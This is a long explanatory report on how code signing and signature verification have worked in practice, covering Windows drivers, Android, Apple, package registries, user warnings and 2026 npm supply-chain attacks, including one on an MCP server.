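Advanced attackers have used this method for more than a decade, according to Landau, a researcher at the security company Elastic, and it is becoming common in ransomware. Cisco Talos' *Exploring vulnerable Windows drivers* gives two examples. HermeticWiper, a program that destroys data, carried drivers from a commercial disk management tool. In January 2024, the operators of the Kasseika ransomware abused another legitimate driver.

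Microsoft keeps a blocklist of individual drivers that Windows refuses to load, instead of relying on revocation. *Exploiting Vulnerable Drivers* (ericlaw, 2026), a post on the text/plain blog, describes two further defences. The first stops programs from saving a known vulnerable driver to the disk. A legitimate device that needs the driver then fails when the user installs it, which causes less trouble than failing later. The second is Microsoft's antivirus program, which blocks drivers that attackers are actively exploiting and that few people need.

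The blocklist also failed to update. In 2020 Microsoft said that it distributed the list through Windows Update. In 2022 the security researcher Will Dormann found that the list on a fully updated copy of Windows 10 dated from December 2019. Microsoft had revised the master list in the meantime, but Windows never downloaded the new version. The Stack's *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for THREE YEARS* reports that Microsoft then rewrote its documentation to say that the list changes with each major release of Windows, and offered a version that administrators could install by hand. Customers who relied on the original description had no protection against newly listed drivers for almost three years.

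### Closing the old exceptions

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft had signed CrowdStrike's driver, but the fault was in a data file that CrowdStrike updated separately. In June 2025, Microsoft announced a preview of a system that lets security products run outside the kernel. This reduces the number of programs that need a driver's powers, though it doesn't make signing requirements stricter.

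In April 2026 Microsoft withdrew default trust from cross-signed drivers, nearly eleven years after announcing that new drivers would need Microsoft's signature. The change applies to recent versions of Windows 11 and to Windows Server 2025. Microsoft chose which old drivers to keep on an allow list using two years of data on the drivers that customers' computers loaded.

Before enforcing the new rule, Windows monitors the drivers on each computer for 100 hours of use and three restarts (two on a server). If it sees a driver that the rule would block, it lets the driver load and starts counting again, so a computer that regularly uses such a driver stays unprotected. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, an ordinary user can't exempt an individual driver and would have to switch off the whole policy. Waxman describes a way for organizations to authorize their own internal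 drivers.

On computers where Windows enforces it, the policy should end most of the abuse that Cisco Talos described. It doesn't address malicious drivers that Microsoft signs by mistake, and it leaves vulnerable drivers to the blocklist.

### Whether the driver rules helped

Trend Micro offers the best evidence that mandatory signing limited malicious drivers at first. In the early years of the requirement, few signed drivers triggered even one antivirus detection. Trend Micro attributes this to the cost of developing modern rootkits and to attackers lacking the skills to get past the new defences. The number of signed malicious drivers rose later. Some of this growth probably reflects the spread of 64-bit Windows, but by 2023 attackers could also get drivers signed with leaked certificates, through Microsoft's own portal or through underground signing services.

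Mandatory signing therefore seems to have kept kernel malware a specialist's tool for several years. It still lets Microsoft block a leaked certificate, a developer account or a particular vulnerable driver once it knows about them. When 32-bit Windows accepted any driver, an attacker could simply compile a new one. But free tools and the exceptions for old hardware made signing easier to get around, and attackers learned to reuse other companies' drivers. The spread of that method to ordinary ransomware suggests that the remaining barrier is low for a gang that already has administrator rights.

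### Android: keys without names

Android accepts keys that developers make themselves, so a developer's signature protects updates but doesn't identify anyone. Each phone maker, however, has a platform key for signing its system software, and an app signed with that key can get the same privileges as the system software. In December 2022, The Hacker News (2022) reported that Google had found malicious apps signed with the platform keys of manufacturers including Samsung and LG. The apps circulated outside official stores. As with Bit9's certificate, the keys were valuable because devices granted so much to software signed with them.

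Google is now also attaching names to developers' keys. Its developer verification scheme requires developers to prove their identity to Google and register their apps. One aim, according to Google's *Android developer verification timeline*, is to remove the "cover of anonymity" from bad actors. The requirement applies to certified phones, which ship with Google's services. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, says these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

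Google set 30 September 2026 as the date when certified phones in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand would start blocking normal installations of unregistered apps from Google Play and from the stores of Samsung, Xiaomi and several other manufacturers. It scheduled the registration requirement to cover all apps on certified phones worldwide in 2027 (*Android developer verification*). Users can still install unregistered apps from a computer or through an "advanced flow" meant for experienced users. Android Developers Blog (2026) reports that most Google Play developers had already verified their identity and that over 99% of their apps were registered. The requirement will therefore mainly affect developers who distribute their apps elsewhere.

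This scheme is too new to have results, but the Windows record gives reason to expect some benefit and some evasion. With a single register, a developer Google has banned can't take the same documents to a more lenient issuer, as an applicant can with CAs. But Microsoft's driver portal was also a single register, and malicious publishers kept getting through it with new accounts.

### Apple: review, and ways around it

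Apple has controlled signing on the iPhone since it opened the App Store in 2008. It reviews each app before releasing it, and the phone runs the app in a sandbox, which normally prevents it from reading other apps' data. Malware has been rare on iPhones whose owners haven't removed these restrictions. Most of the known exceptions used flaws in the phone's software, but some used the signing system.

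Apple issues enterprise certificates so that companies can distribute in-house apps to their employees without App Store review. It checks the company's identity and relies on the company to keep the apps internal. In January 2019, the news site TechCrunch revealed that Facebook had paid members of the public to install an app, signed with its enterprise certificate, that monitored their phone use. Journalists soon found pirated, gambling and pornographic apps distributed under other companies' certificates. That spring, security researchers reported that an iPhone version of Exodus, an Italian surveillance program, had spread in the same way. Apple was the only issuer, but it had no more control than a CA over what certificate holders signed.

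Apple did have a much better way to revoke certificates. An iPhone checks in-house certificates with Apple and won't open an app whose certificate Apple has revoked. Apple revoked Facebook's enterprise certificate the day after TechCrunch's report. The offending app stopped working, and so did Facebook's harmless internal apps on employees' phones.

In the XcodeGhost case of September 2015, Apple's review failed too. Developers use Apple's Xcode program to build iPhone apps. Downloading it from Apple was slow in China, so some developers got copies from a file-sharing service. Somebody had altered these copies to insert extra code into every app built with them. The developers signed the apps without knowing this, and Apple approved them for the App Store. One was a version of WeChat, the most popular messaging app in China. According to internal Apple emails made public in 2021 during a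 lawsuit by the games company Epic, the altered copies affected about 2,500 apps and 128 million users.

The attack resembled the one on SolarWinds, but a signature check could have stopped this one. Apple signs Xcode, and an altered copy would have failed the Mac's check unless the developer bypassed or disabled it. Developers whose apps reached millions had skipped that check. The consequences were mild for an incident of this size. The inserted code collected details about the phone and the app, and the sandbox prevented it from accessing other apps' data. Apple removed the infected apps and told developers to rebuild them with a genuine copy of Xcode.

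Apple lets developers distribute Mac programs outside its store, but by 2020 it required new ones to be notarised before they would open normally. The developer signs the program and sends it to Apple, which scans it automatically for malware and issues a "ticket" if it finds none. In August 2020, Peter Dantini, a college student, found a fake website for Homebrew, a popular tool for installing Mac software. The site offered a notarised download, which Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle identified as Shlayer, a common program for installing adware. Apple revoked the developer's certificate the same day. Within two days, the site was offering new copies that Apple had notarised under a different developer account.

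### What signing contributed by itself

The iPhone's good record could owe as much to review, sandboxing or remote removal as to signing. It helps to compare routes by which software reaches users, since they combine these defences differently:

| Route | Who checks the publisher | Review before release | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-signed Windows driver | A CA | None | No |
| Microsoft-signed driver | A CA and Microsoft | Automated scan, often with tests | No |
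| Notarised Mac program | Apple | Automated scan | Often not |
| In-house iPhone app | Apple | None | Yes |
| App Store app | Apple | Yes | Yes |
| Android app from outside Google Play, before verification | Nobody | None required | Yes |
| Google Play app | Google | Yes | Yes |

Google's security report for 2018 found potentially harmful apps on 0.08% of the Android devices that installed apps only from Google Play, and on 0.68% of those that also used other sources. Android requires a signature on every app, and developers signed the apps in both groups with keys they had made, so the presence of a signature can't explain the eightfold difference. Google's review is the obvious possible explanation, but people who install apps from elsewhere may also take more risks, and some buy cheaper phones with poorer security.

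Comparing 64-bit and 32-bit Windows came closer to isolating the effect of signatures, because only the 64-bit editions required signed drivers. Around 2010, Microsoft's security reports showed lower infection rates for the 64-bit editions. But these editions also had a separate defence against changes to the kernel, and Microsoft noted that their users tended to be more technically skilled. The reports also counted all kinds of malware, most of which never needed a driver.

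Evidence from "jailbroken" iPhones, whose owners have removed Apple's restrictions to install what they like, also suggests that signature checks help keep malware out. In 2015, researchers found that malware called KeyRaider had stolen more than 225,000 Apple account logins from such phones. Jailbreaking disables the signature check but also weakens the sandbox, so here too the thefts can't be attributed to the missing check alone.

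No published infection rates seem to separate the effect of signing from that of the other defences. Looking for a separate effect may be a mistake, because signing and app review depend on each other. Apple's review could achieve little if iPhones also ran any program from the internet. Mandatory signing forces software through that review and lets Apple stop an app after release. The enterprise certificates let software get an accepted signature without the review, and they were widely misused even though the phones still checked every signature.

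The case for controlled signing is strong for the iPhone, where Apple allowed few exceptions and phones act on its revocations, but weaker for Windows drivers. Microsoft had to support decades of old hardware, and attackers could also use each exception it made for honest customers. When a malicious driver did get through, no sandbox contained it.

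## Whether anyone checks: experiments and usage data on verification

An iPhone checks the signature on every app and refuses the app if the check fails. Most other systems leave out at least one of these steps. Some let the user continue after a failed check, and others check signatures only if someone has turned checking on. Figures on how much software publishers sign therefore don't show how much protection users get.

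### Four quantities that multiply

Four quantities are easy to confuse: the share of software that publishers sign, the share of those signatures that a recipient could verify, the share of installations in which the recipient's software checks the signature, and the share of failed checks that stop the installation. The verification rate combines the last two.

Suppose an attacker replaces 1,000 downloads with altered copies but has no publisher's signing key. An altered copy stands out only if the genuine program normally carries a signature that works. If the four shares are *s*, *q*, *c* and *b*, and they are independent, signing stops 1,000 × *s* × *q* × *c* × *b* of the copies. The numbers in this table are invented:

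| Imaginary system | Signed (*s*) | Verifiable (*q*) | Checked (*c*) | Failures blocked (*b*) | Copies stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry that requires signing and leaves checking to users | 100% | 75% | 2% | 100% | 15 |
| Computer that checks by default but lets users continue | 40% | 90% | 100% | 50% | 180 |
| Phone that checks by default and refuses | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 990 |

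The registry in the first row would stop 20 copies instead of 15 if it repaired every faulty signature, or 750 if its installer checked every download.

The product of the four shares is only a rough guide. The shares aren't independent, since people who switch on a check probably choose signed software more often than others do. An attacker with a stolen key or a fraudulent certificate also passes the check, whatever the shares are.

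### Signed and verifiable: four registries

The best data on the first two quantities come from Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*. They examined Maven Central, the main registry for Java, as well as PyPI, Docker Hub and Hugging Face. Docker Hub distributes container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, and Hugging Face distributes machine-learning models. The researchers kept packages with at least five versions between 2015 and 2023. This left them with between about 50,000 and 205,000 packages per registry, after they had cut Maven Central to a sample because of the volume of downloads. The results for 2023 were:

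| Registry | Signed | Sound, among the signed | Signed and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 97.1% | 72.9% | 71% |
| Docker Hub | 1.0% | 100% | 1% |
| PyPI | 0.2% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | 0.1% | 23.9% | 0.01% |

Maven Central is the only one of the four registries that requires signatures, and it has done so since 2005. Even there, 27% of signatures failed, going by the categories in the paper's table, although its summary gives the figure as 24%. On Maven Central and PyPI, over 99% of the faults lay with the public key. The key had expired, its owner had revoked it, it was unusable, or the researchers couldn't find it on any of the four key servers that responded reliably.

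Schorlemmer and colleagues counted a signature as faulty if its key had expired by the time they checked, so some of these signatures were probably valid when made. Of the Maven files whose key had expired, publishers signed 16.8% after the expiry date, so those signatures were never valid. Most of the others were presumably valid at first. Authenticode deals with this problem through independent timestamps, which these registries' signatures lack.

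Hugging Face didn't publish its users' keys, so outsiders had to rely on the site's own label to tell which signatures were valid. Each signature also covers only one set of changes to a model, and earlier changes may be unsigned.

To find out what makes publishers sign, the researchers compared signing rates before and after several events. In March 2018 PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and its signing rate fell. In September 2019 Docker Hub began to show more information about each image, and its rate rose from the start of 2020. Neither the SolarWinds attack nor an April 2019 break-in at Docker Hub, after which more than 100,000 users had to secure their accounts, made a clear difference anywhere. The researchers set a strict significance threshold of 1%, and three of the comparisons involving these two attacks had p-values of about 2%. The attacks may therefore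 have had a small effect, but it would be much smaller than the effect of a rule.

Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that mandates raise the number of signatures and dedicated tools raise their quality. The gap between Maven Central and the other registries is so large that the first conclusion is hard to doubt, though it rests on only one registry with a mandate. The second is nearly true by definition, because Docker's tool doesn't let anyone upload a faulty signature. The researchers could therefore record only whether a signature existed. Few people signed, even with the tool available.

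The researchers also found that, outside Maven Central, a package was about 40 times as likely to have a signature if an earlier version had one. They take this as evidence that starting to sign is the hard part. It could equally mean that a few maintainers care about signing and the rest don't.

### Signed and verifiable: Windows programs

No single registry lists all Windows programs, so Jafari (2020) collected free programs from eight download sites in August 2019 for *Measuring the Effectiveness of Microsoft Authenticode*, a master's thesis at Concordia University. Of the 79,128 distinct programs, 35% were signed. Windows accepted the signature on 88% of the signed programs that Jafari classed as benign. A signature did not indicate quality, since 58% of the potentially unwanted programs (PUPs) in the collection were signed, compared with a third of the benign programs.

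Jafari lists what was wrong with the signatures on 1,434 benign programs. More than half had an expired certificate. Most of the rest had a revoked certificate or one that Windows couldn't trace to a trusted root. Only eight had a signature that didn't match the file. So a failed check on ordinary free software is seldom a sign of tampering, and users can learn to ignore the warning because doing so usually causes them no harm.

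Windows also accepted some certificates that it should have rejected. Jafari recombined parts of the real certificates into 500,000 artificial ones, many of which broke the industry's rules. Microsoft's signing tool accepted 294,255 of them, and Windows then rejected 81% of the files signed with these. But Windows could accept certificates meant for timestamping or for identifying websites. This would be serious if it worked with a genuine website certificate, because CAs issue those after much lighter checks, but Jafari didn't show that it does. Only three certificates in the real downloads had this fault, and all three failed for other reasons.

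The check also covers less than a user might think: Windows checks an installer when the user starts it, but many installers then install other programs. Kim and colleagues looked at 25 million events in which one program had downloaded or installed another. Both programs were signed in only 11.8% of these events, and both came from the same publisher in 2.7%.

### The strict check that stayed optional

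Authenticode's hash doesn't cover the part of the file that holds the signature, so an attacker can add data there without breaking the signature. Microsoft's stricter check treats a file with such extra data as unsigned. Microsoft shipped the check in December 2013, switched off, and planned to turn it on for everyone on 10 June 2014 (Microsoft, 2013). In May it postponed this to 12 August. On 29 July it dropped the plan because its work with customers had shown that the "impact to existing software could be high".

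Installers that a website customizes for each download were most at risk. With the strict check on, users would see warnings about them. If an organization allowed only software from named publishers, its rules might block these installers.

Microsoft gave no figure for how many programs would fail the strict check, but Jafari's collection provides a rough one for 2019. Of the 27,789 signed programs, 24 had extra data in the signature region and still passed the normal check. None of the 24 was benign, so the strict check would not have blocked any honest publisher's program in that sample. However, download sites usually give everyone the same file, so the sample probably misses the customized installers that worried Microsoft. An Adobe installer was also still failing the strict check in 2024. In an administrators' forum thread, *Understanding the Operational Impact of Enabling "EnableCertPaddingCheck"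 for CVE-2013-3900*, one participant reports no problems after switching it on, but that is only one organization's experience.

GCVE's vulnerability database entry *WinVerifyTrust Signature Validation Vulnerability* (2013) reproduces a later Microsoft notice confirming that the check is available on supported versions of Windows 10 and 11 and will remain optional. According to the entry, CISA lists the flaw as exploited by attackers. In March 2023, for instance, the attackers who hijacked an update of the business phone program 3CX hid code in a file that Microsoft had signed, and the signature still validated. *Beyond the Signature* (Uzan, 2026), published by the security company Morphisec, describes attackers hiding malware in the same part of the file.

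Compatibility probably weighs so heavily because a broken installer brings complaints to its publisher and to Microsoft within hours, while a forgery that passes the check may go unnoticed for months. The longer Windows accepts a sloppy format, the more publishers come to depend on it, so Microsoft could have avoided this dependence only by enforcing the format strictly in 1996.

### Copied signatures and antivirus products

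Windows recognizes copied signatures as invalid, yet most of the signed malware in Zhao and colleagues' collection carried a copied or malformed one. To test whether a copied signature helps an attacker, Kim and colleagues copied one onto a harmless calculator program and put the program on a website. Chrome and Internet Explorer blocked the download until the researchers removed ".exe" from the file's name. Windows 7, 8.1 and 10 warned about the program if it came from the web but not if it came from a USB stick. Windows always showed a prompt naming an unknown source when a program asked for administrator rights, but it never refused to run anything.

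That left antivirus software as the last defence. The researchers took five recent, unsigned ransomware samples, each detected by 56 to 58 antivirus products on VirusTotal. They then took two signatures, with their expired certificates, that malware authors had already copied in real attacks, and added each signature to each sample to make ten new files. A product that checked signatures properly would have found that none of them matched the files they were attached to.

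Thirty-four products that had detected the unsigned ransomware missed at least one of the signed copies. nProtect, Tencent and Palo Alto each missed eight of the ten, Microsoft and Symantec missed two each, and Kaspersky missed one. The detection rate fell by 20.7% on average. The paper doesn't specify whether this is in percentage points or relative to the original rate, but the misses it lists total 118 across the ten files. That is about 12 of roughly 57 detections per file, which fits a relative drop.

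Kim and colleagues believe that many antivirus products use signatures to decide which files to scan first or skip, without properly verifying the signatures. One company confirmed this fault in its product and said it would fix it. Another acknowledged the report without giving details.

The experiment was small, and it may overstate the effect of the signature itself. Adding any data to a file changes its fingerprint, so a product that recognizes malware by fingerprint might have missed the altered copy anyway. The researchers don't report testing files with meaningless data of the same length added. Products also behave somewhat differently on VirusTotal than on a customer's computer, and this test dates from 2017. About 45 products still detected the average file, so the copied signature reduced detection without preventing it. However, copying a signature is free, and fewer products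 detected the files with copied signatures than the unsigned files, even though a copied signature should make a file look more suspicious.

### How people respond to warnings

When Windows finds a fault in a program's signature, it mostly lets the user decide whether to run the program. *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?* (Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov, 2010) studied how 45 people handled their user accounts and Windows' prompts for administrator rights, and concluded that 69% didn't use the prompts correctly.

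*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used a much larger sample of more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to real users. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. Warnings about a website's certificate are the closest parallel to warnings about a bad code signature, and people continued past a third of those in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

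Most people stopped when the browser warned them that a site was dangerous. They were more willing to continue past a certificate warning, perhaps because certificate faults are often innocent, as they were in Jafari's programs. The difference between the two browsers suggests that the warning's design also matters, although their users and settings differed too. The study didn't cover Windows' unknown-publisher warning, so these rates can't simply be used for *b* in the table above.

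*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a better dialog would help people notice signs of a harmful program. Participants thought they had to install a browser plug-in to do a task on another company's website. They then saw an imitation of their own system's installation dialog, with clues that the program might be harmful, such as an odd publisher name. Some versions made people wait until they had attended to the important line, and people who saw these versions were significantly less likely to ignore the clues. In another experiment, participants got used to a dialog before critical information appeared in it. Those who saw the versions that made people wait were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. The benefit is less certain to last through years of daily use, and a user who reads the publisher name carefully will still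 be fooled by a certificate in the name of a real company.

### Optional checks on PyPI

For years, PyPI accepted signatures made with PGP, an older system in which people publish their own keys without a CA. Python's standard package installer, pip, never checked them. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) announced in May 2023 that the registry would ignore new PGP signatures.

The decision drew on an audit of the previous three years, which found about 50,000 signatures from 1,069 keys. About 30% of the keys weren't on any major public key server, and nearly half of the rest had expired or had no valid link to an identity. That left 36% of the keys usable. Even if every signature had come from those keys, only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that time would have been covered. Schorlemmer and colleagues' figure of 48% for 2023 is higher, probably because they counted signatures rather than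 keys and used a looser identity test.

The audit measured the first two quantities but not the third. *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, an announcement on the Python forum, says that "basically nobody used" the feature. This is an inference, but a reasonable one, since few people could have succeeded in checking signatures that can't be verified.

An earlier attempt to count the people who checked signatures had produced no reliable figure. In *PyPI and GPG Signatures*, a 2016 mailing-list discussion, Stufft reported searching the source code of Debian, a free operating system whose volunteers repackage thousands of programs. He found 14 packages set up to check a PyPI signature, but thought his search had missed others and that the number meant little. Warsaw (2016), replying there, quotes Stufft as knowing of only one tool that made such checks, Debian's own. Stufft added that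 when a check failed, Debian's volunteers quite often switched it off or accepted the new key without investigating. An attacker who replaced both the package and the key might then have got through.

Some people did check signatures. A packager complained on Launchpad, a bug-tracking site, that PyPI broke build processes when it removed its links to signature files. Someone in the forum thread argued that PyPI was partly responsible for the low use, because its administrators had hinted for years that they might drop the feature. The fall in signing after March 2018 supports this argument. Wider use would not have fixed the old system, though, because more users would still have needed keys that they couldn't find.

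### Docker Content Trust

Docker Content Trust, introduced in 2015, let publishers sign container images and let users refuse any image without a valid signature. The tools were good and a failed check stopped the download, but users had to switch the check on. Docker (2025) reported that fewer than 0.05% of downloads from Docker Hub used Content Trust. At that rate, if an attacker had replaced 1,000 images at random, the check would have stopped fewer than one on average.

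The figure counts downloads, many of them automated, so the share of people or companies who used the check could be higher or lower. It also dates from a time when the system was in decline. But the system was ten years old by then and had the support of the company that ran both the registry and the standard download program.

In August 2025, late in the life of Docker's signature check, certificates for Docker's own official images began to expire, and users' computers couldn't easily replace their stored copies. Downloads started to fail, but only for users who had the check on, and Docker recommended switching it off as a workaround. By September, the signature service for Docker Hub produced "failures in most cases", according to *trust*, a change to Docker's software by van Stijn.

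Docker scheduled the final shutdown for 8 December 2026, after several planned four-hour outages to expose anyone who still depended on the service. It recommends two newer signing tools and separate software that allows only signed images to run. Users again have to set up that enforcement themselves.

### Checking by default

These cases suggest that signatures get checked routinely only where the platform does it by default, and that the checks reliably stop something only where the platform also refuses whatever fails. Debian has both default and optional checks. Its package manager, apt, checks the signature on Debian's catalogue of packages by default and normally refuses a catalogue without one. Debian's volunteers can also check signatures on source code from outside the project, but this is optional. In *Pre-PEP discussion*, a thread on the Python forum, a Debian packager had just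 learned that Debian wasn't checking the signatures on Python itself.

Windows also fits the explanation and shows why both halves matter. It checks downloaded programs automatically, so the third quantity is high, but people can still run a program that fails the check. Windows does refuse to load drivers that fail its check, so attackers had to find keys, exceptions or flawed drivers to get around it.

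Few platforms block files that lack a valid signature, largely because so many files lack one. Only 29% of the benign programs in Jafari's collection had a signature that Windows accepted, so a strict rule would have blocked the other 71%. On Maven Central, after 18 years of compulsory signing, the same rule would have rejected about 29% of the files from 2023, and developers would soon have switched off any tool that enforced it.

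A platform can't refuse bad signatures until nearly all honest publishers make good ones, and publishers have little reason to fix signatures that nobody checks. Apple avoided this problem by requiring signatures from the App Store's first day, when there were no old apps to break. Microsoft had to solve it gradually for drivers, which took nearly eleven years and an allow list.

The provenance attestations on npm and PyPI should make verification easier. The build service creates them automatically with short-lived keys, so maintainers have no key to lose, forget to publish or let expire. But when npm introduced them in 2023 and PyPI followed in 2024, neither registry's standard installer checked them by default. William Woodruff, an engineer who audited PyPI's old signatures, wrote in a discussion of their removal, *Removing PGP from PyPI (2023)*, that the hard next step was to have the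 installer do the verification. Some programs that run AI agents have since similarly failed to check the tool versions that their users had fixed in advance.

Of these figures, only Docker's is a verification rate. The Maven and PyPI studies counted signatures, the Windows studies didn't record how often a failed check made someone stop, and the PyPI data end before PyPI introduced attestations. None of these figures shows how many npm or PyPI users verify attestations today. The registries are well placed to estimate that number, because a program normally has to request an attestation from them before checking it.

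## Incidents in 2026: malicious agent tools and packages that passed the checks

In 2026, attackers published several malicious packages on the npm registry with genuine provenance attestations. One was an MCP server, the closest case so far to malware in a signed agent tool. The others were ordinary JavaScript packages.

### An MCP server with a genuine attestation

On 9 September 2026, somebody took over the maintainer's account for @dforge-core/dforge-mcp, a legitimate MCP server on npm, and used it for 105 minutes. The intruder's first release, version 0.2.20, failed to install. The next, 0.2.21, contained malware and remained the latest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds. Infosecurity Magazine took these times from a report by the security company CloudSEK. When the report came out on 20 September, neither the maintainer nor two large public vulnerability databases had published a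 warning, so this description of the attack relies on one vendor's investigation.

The project used trusted publishing, so npm accepted any release from the project's build workflow on GitHub, and the intruder did not need an npm password. The source code was also on GitHub, and anyone who could change it could also change the workflow. The intruder set the workflow to start a release after every change, and 14 minutes later edited it again so that it could publish unattended.

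GitHub then built the package, and Sigstore, a free signing service with a public log, recorded the attestation. The attestation accurately showed that the project's own workflow had built version 0.2.21 from a particular commit, or saved set of changes, in the project's own repository, but the intruder had written that commit. As CloudSEK put it, provenance "attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest". The package would also have passed npm's optional signature check.

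The attestation was still useful afterwards because it identified the commit that contained the malware. An Authenticode signature would have given only the publisher's name. But to protect users, someone would have had to inspect the commit before the release, and the malicious code was a single line in a 99-kilobyte file. CloudSEK suggests that projects set up an alert for any change to the conditions that start a release. In this case, the alert would have gone off 14 minutes before the workflow could publish.

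CloudSEK named the malware GHAPPIER. It ran when the MCP server started, rather than at installation, and ultimately gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Anyone who installed version 0.2.21 without starting the server was not infected, but few users probably avoided it this way because agents usually start their MCP servers automatically. Otherwise, this was an ordinary attack on a software package, since the malware didn't need to mislead the model through a tool definition.

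CloudSEK found traces of the same malware in 73 files across at least 65 public repositories. In one of these repositories, it also found a second program that exactly matched PolinRider, a campaign that other researchers had tracked since March. Because PolinRider steals login credentials, CloudSEK thinks it was the most likely way into the maintainer's account, but could not establish this. Some researchers attribute PolinRider to North Korea, but CloudSEK's own check did not confirm that.

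CloudSEK found no evidence that the attack had compromised any organization, but the servers that supplied each stage of the malware were still responding five days after npm stopped offering version 0.2.21, so leftover copies remained dangerous. The second program was even harder to cut off because there was no web address to shut down. It read its settings from a transaction on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, which had cost about 20 cents.

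### The package attacks that came before

TanStack is a family of widely used JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026), the project's own report, states that all of them were published between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC and that nobody stole an npm token. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the attacker combined an unsafe workflow for outside contributions with a poisoned cache of files that the project's build jobs reuse. Malicious code from the cache then took the short-lived publishing credential from the build machine's memory.

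The project's tests failed during that build, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step. The attacker's code published the malware anyway, as the security company Strobes explains. The attestations named TanStack's usual release workflow on its main branch, as they would for a legitimate release. But the malware had come through the cache, so anyone who traced the attestations to that branch would have found harmless source code. SolarWinds' customers were in the same position in 2020.

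Grafana Labs, a monitoring-software company, was among the victims. It concluded in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the intrusion had stayed within its GitHub environment and had not reached customers' production systems. It hired the security company Mandiant to audit that conclusion. The incident shows that a project's signed release can lead to an extortion attempt against a company that had done nothing unusual.

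In July an attacker attacked AsyncAPI, an open-source project for describing how programs exchange messages. Microsoft (2026) found that trusted publishing had again delivered the malware. The records show that a vulnerable workflow processed the attacker's code and that the project's automated account later uploaded changes for the attacker, but not how the attacker obtained that account's credential. Someone had tested for the workflow's weakness on 29 April, and a fix proposed on 17 May was still under review when the attack happened.

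The attack on keyv, a caching library, was much larger, if the published figures are right. On 4 August somebody took over the GitHub account behind the library, put malicious code on the main branch and released it with valid provenance. The malware was a worm. It searched each computer for passwords and access tokens, and used any package-publishing tokens it found to release poisoned versions of the victim's own packages.

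Brad LaPorte, chief marketing officer of the security company Morphisec, wrote in an SC Media commentary that keyv has roughly 127 million downloads a week and that the worm spread to more than 1,280 packages within hours. Both figures are unconfirmed. He mentions researchers at two other vendors who were watching the worm spread, but doesn't attribute the totals to them. He also says the infected packages account for more than two billion installs a month, which presumably refers to their normal traffic, not installs of the malware.

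Even a correct download figure would be a poor guide to the number of victims. At 127 million a week, keyv would average about 12,600 downloads a minute, but many programs request a fixed older version and would not have received the malicious one. Estimating the number of victims would require download counts for the malicious versions alone.

On 28 August, an attacker released 10 malicious versions of @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen, a package with 671,000 downloads a month. *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again*, by the security vendor SafeDep, traces this to a release workflow that didn't check whether the person starting it belonged to the project. Any GitHub user could therefore make the workflow run outside code with permission to publish.

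| Attack | How the attacker reached the release process | Was the malware in the project's own source? |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack, 11 May | Poisoned build cache | No |
| AsyncAPI, July | The project's automated account | Probably |
| keyv, 4 August | Hijacked GitHub account | Yes |
| openapi-react-query-codegen, 28 August | Workflow that outsiders could start | Probably not |
| dforge-mcp, 9 September | Hijacked maintainer account | Yes |

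Provenance is more useful when the malware is in the project's own source, because a careful reader can follow the attestation to the harmful change. When the malware is not in the source, a clean rebuild is the better test, as it would have been for SolarWinds. Neither check is practical for someone who just wants to install a package, so both depend on researchers or maintainers doing them quickly.

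The keyv worm spread by stealing other publishers' stored tokens, so it would probably have spread more slowly if more publishers had replaced their tokens with trusted publishing. But projects that adopt trusted publishing have to guard their workflows as carefully as they once guarded their tokens. Nobody has counted the thefts that trusted publishing prevented, so these incidents can't show whether it reduced attacks overall.

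LaPorte recommends turning off the scripts that npm runs automatically during installation, and says this would block the whole class of attack. It would have stopped the keyv malware, which ran from such a script, but not the malicious MCP server, which ran only when someone started it, or the AsyncAPI malware, which ran when another program loaded the package.

### Publishers identified by reusable names

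In the attacks on keyv and dforge-mcp, npm correctly identified the project, but the wrong person controlled it. Bloom Security found that npm could also misidentify the project. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* describes the flaw.

When maintainers set up trusted publishing, they tell npm which GitHub repository may release their package. npm recorded the repository's name. But when the owner renames, transfers or deletes a repository, somebody else may be able to take its old name. GitHub also gives every repository and owner a permanent number and includes both numbers in the credential it sends to npm, but npm didn't check them. A stranger who registered an abandoned name could therefore publish new versions of a package whose trusted publishing settings still listed that name.

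Bloom tested this from start to finish on its own package and repositories. It counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with a combined total of over a million downloads a month, an average of several hundred each. GitHub permanently retires some popular names, but Bloom says it counted only names a stranger could have claimed. It has withheld the list of packages, so outsiders can't check the count. Bloom's researcher Golan Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

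A package published this way would also have a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository. Help Net Security advises users to check that an attestation names the repository they expect, which works if they know the project has moved. A user who compares the attestation with an older release would see the same name on both, because the attacker has taken over the old name.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it three days later. Bloom says it received its last reply on 8 July and that six later messages went unanswered. GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing arrangement now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not say in its statement whether this also applies to arrangements that had published packages before the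 change. According to Bloom, npm's equivalent arrangement with GitLab, a GitHub rival, has the same weakness.

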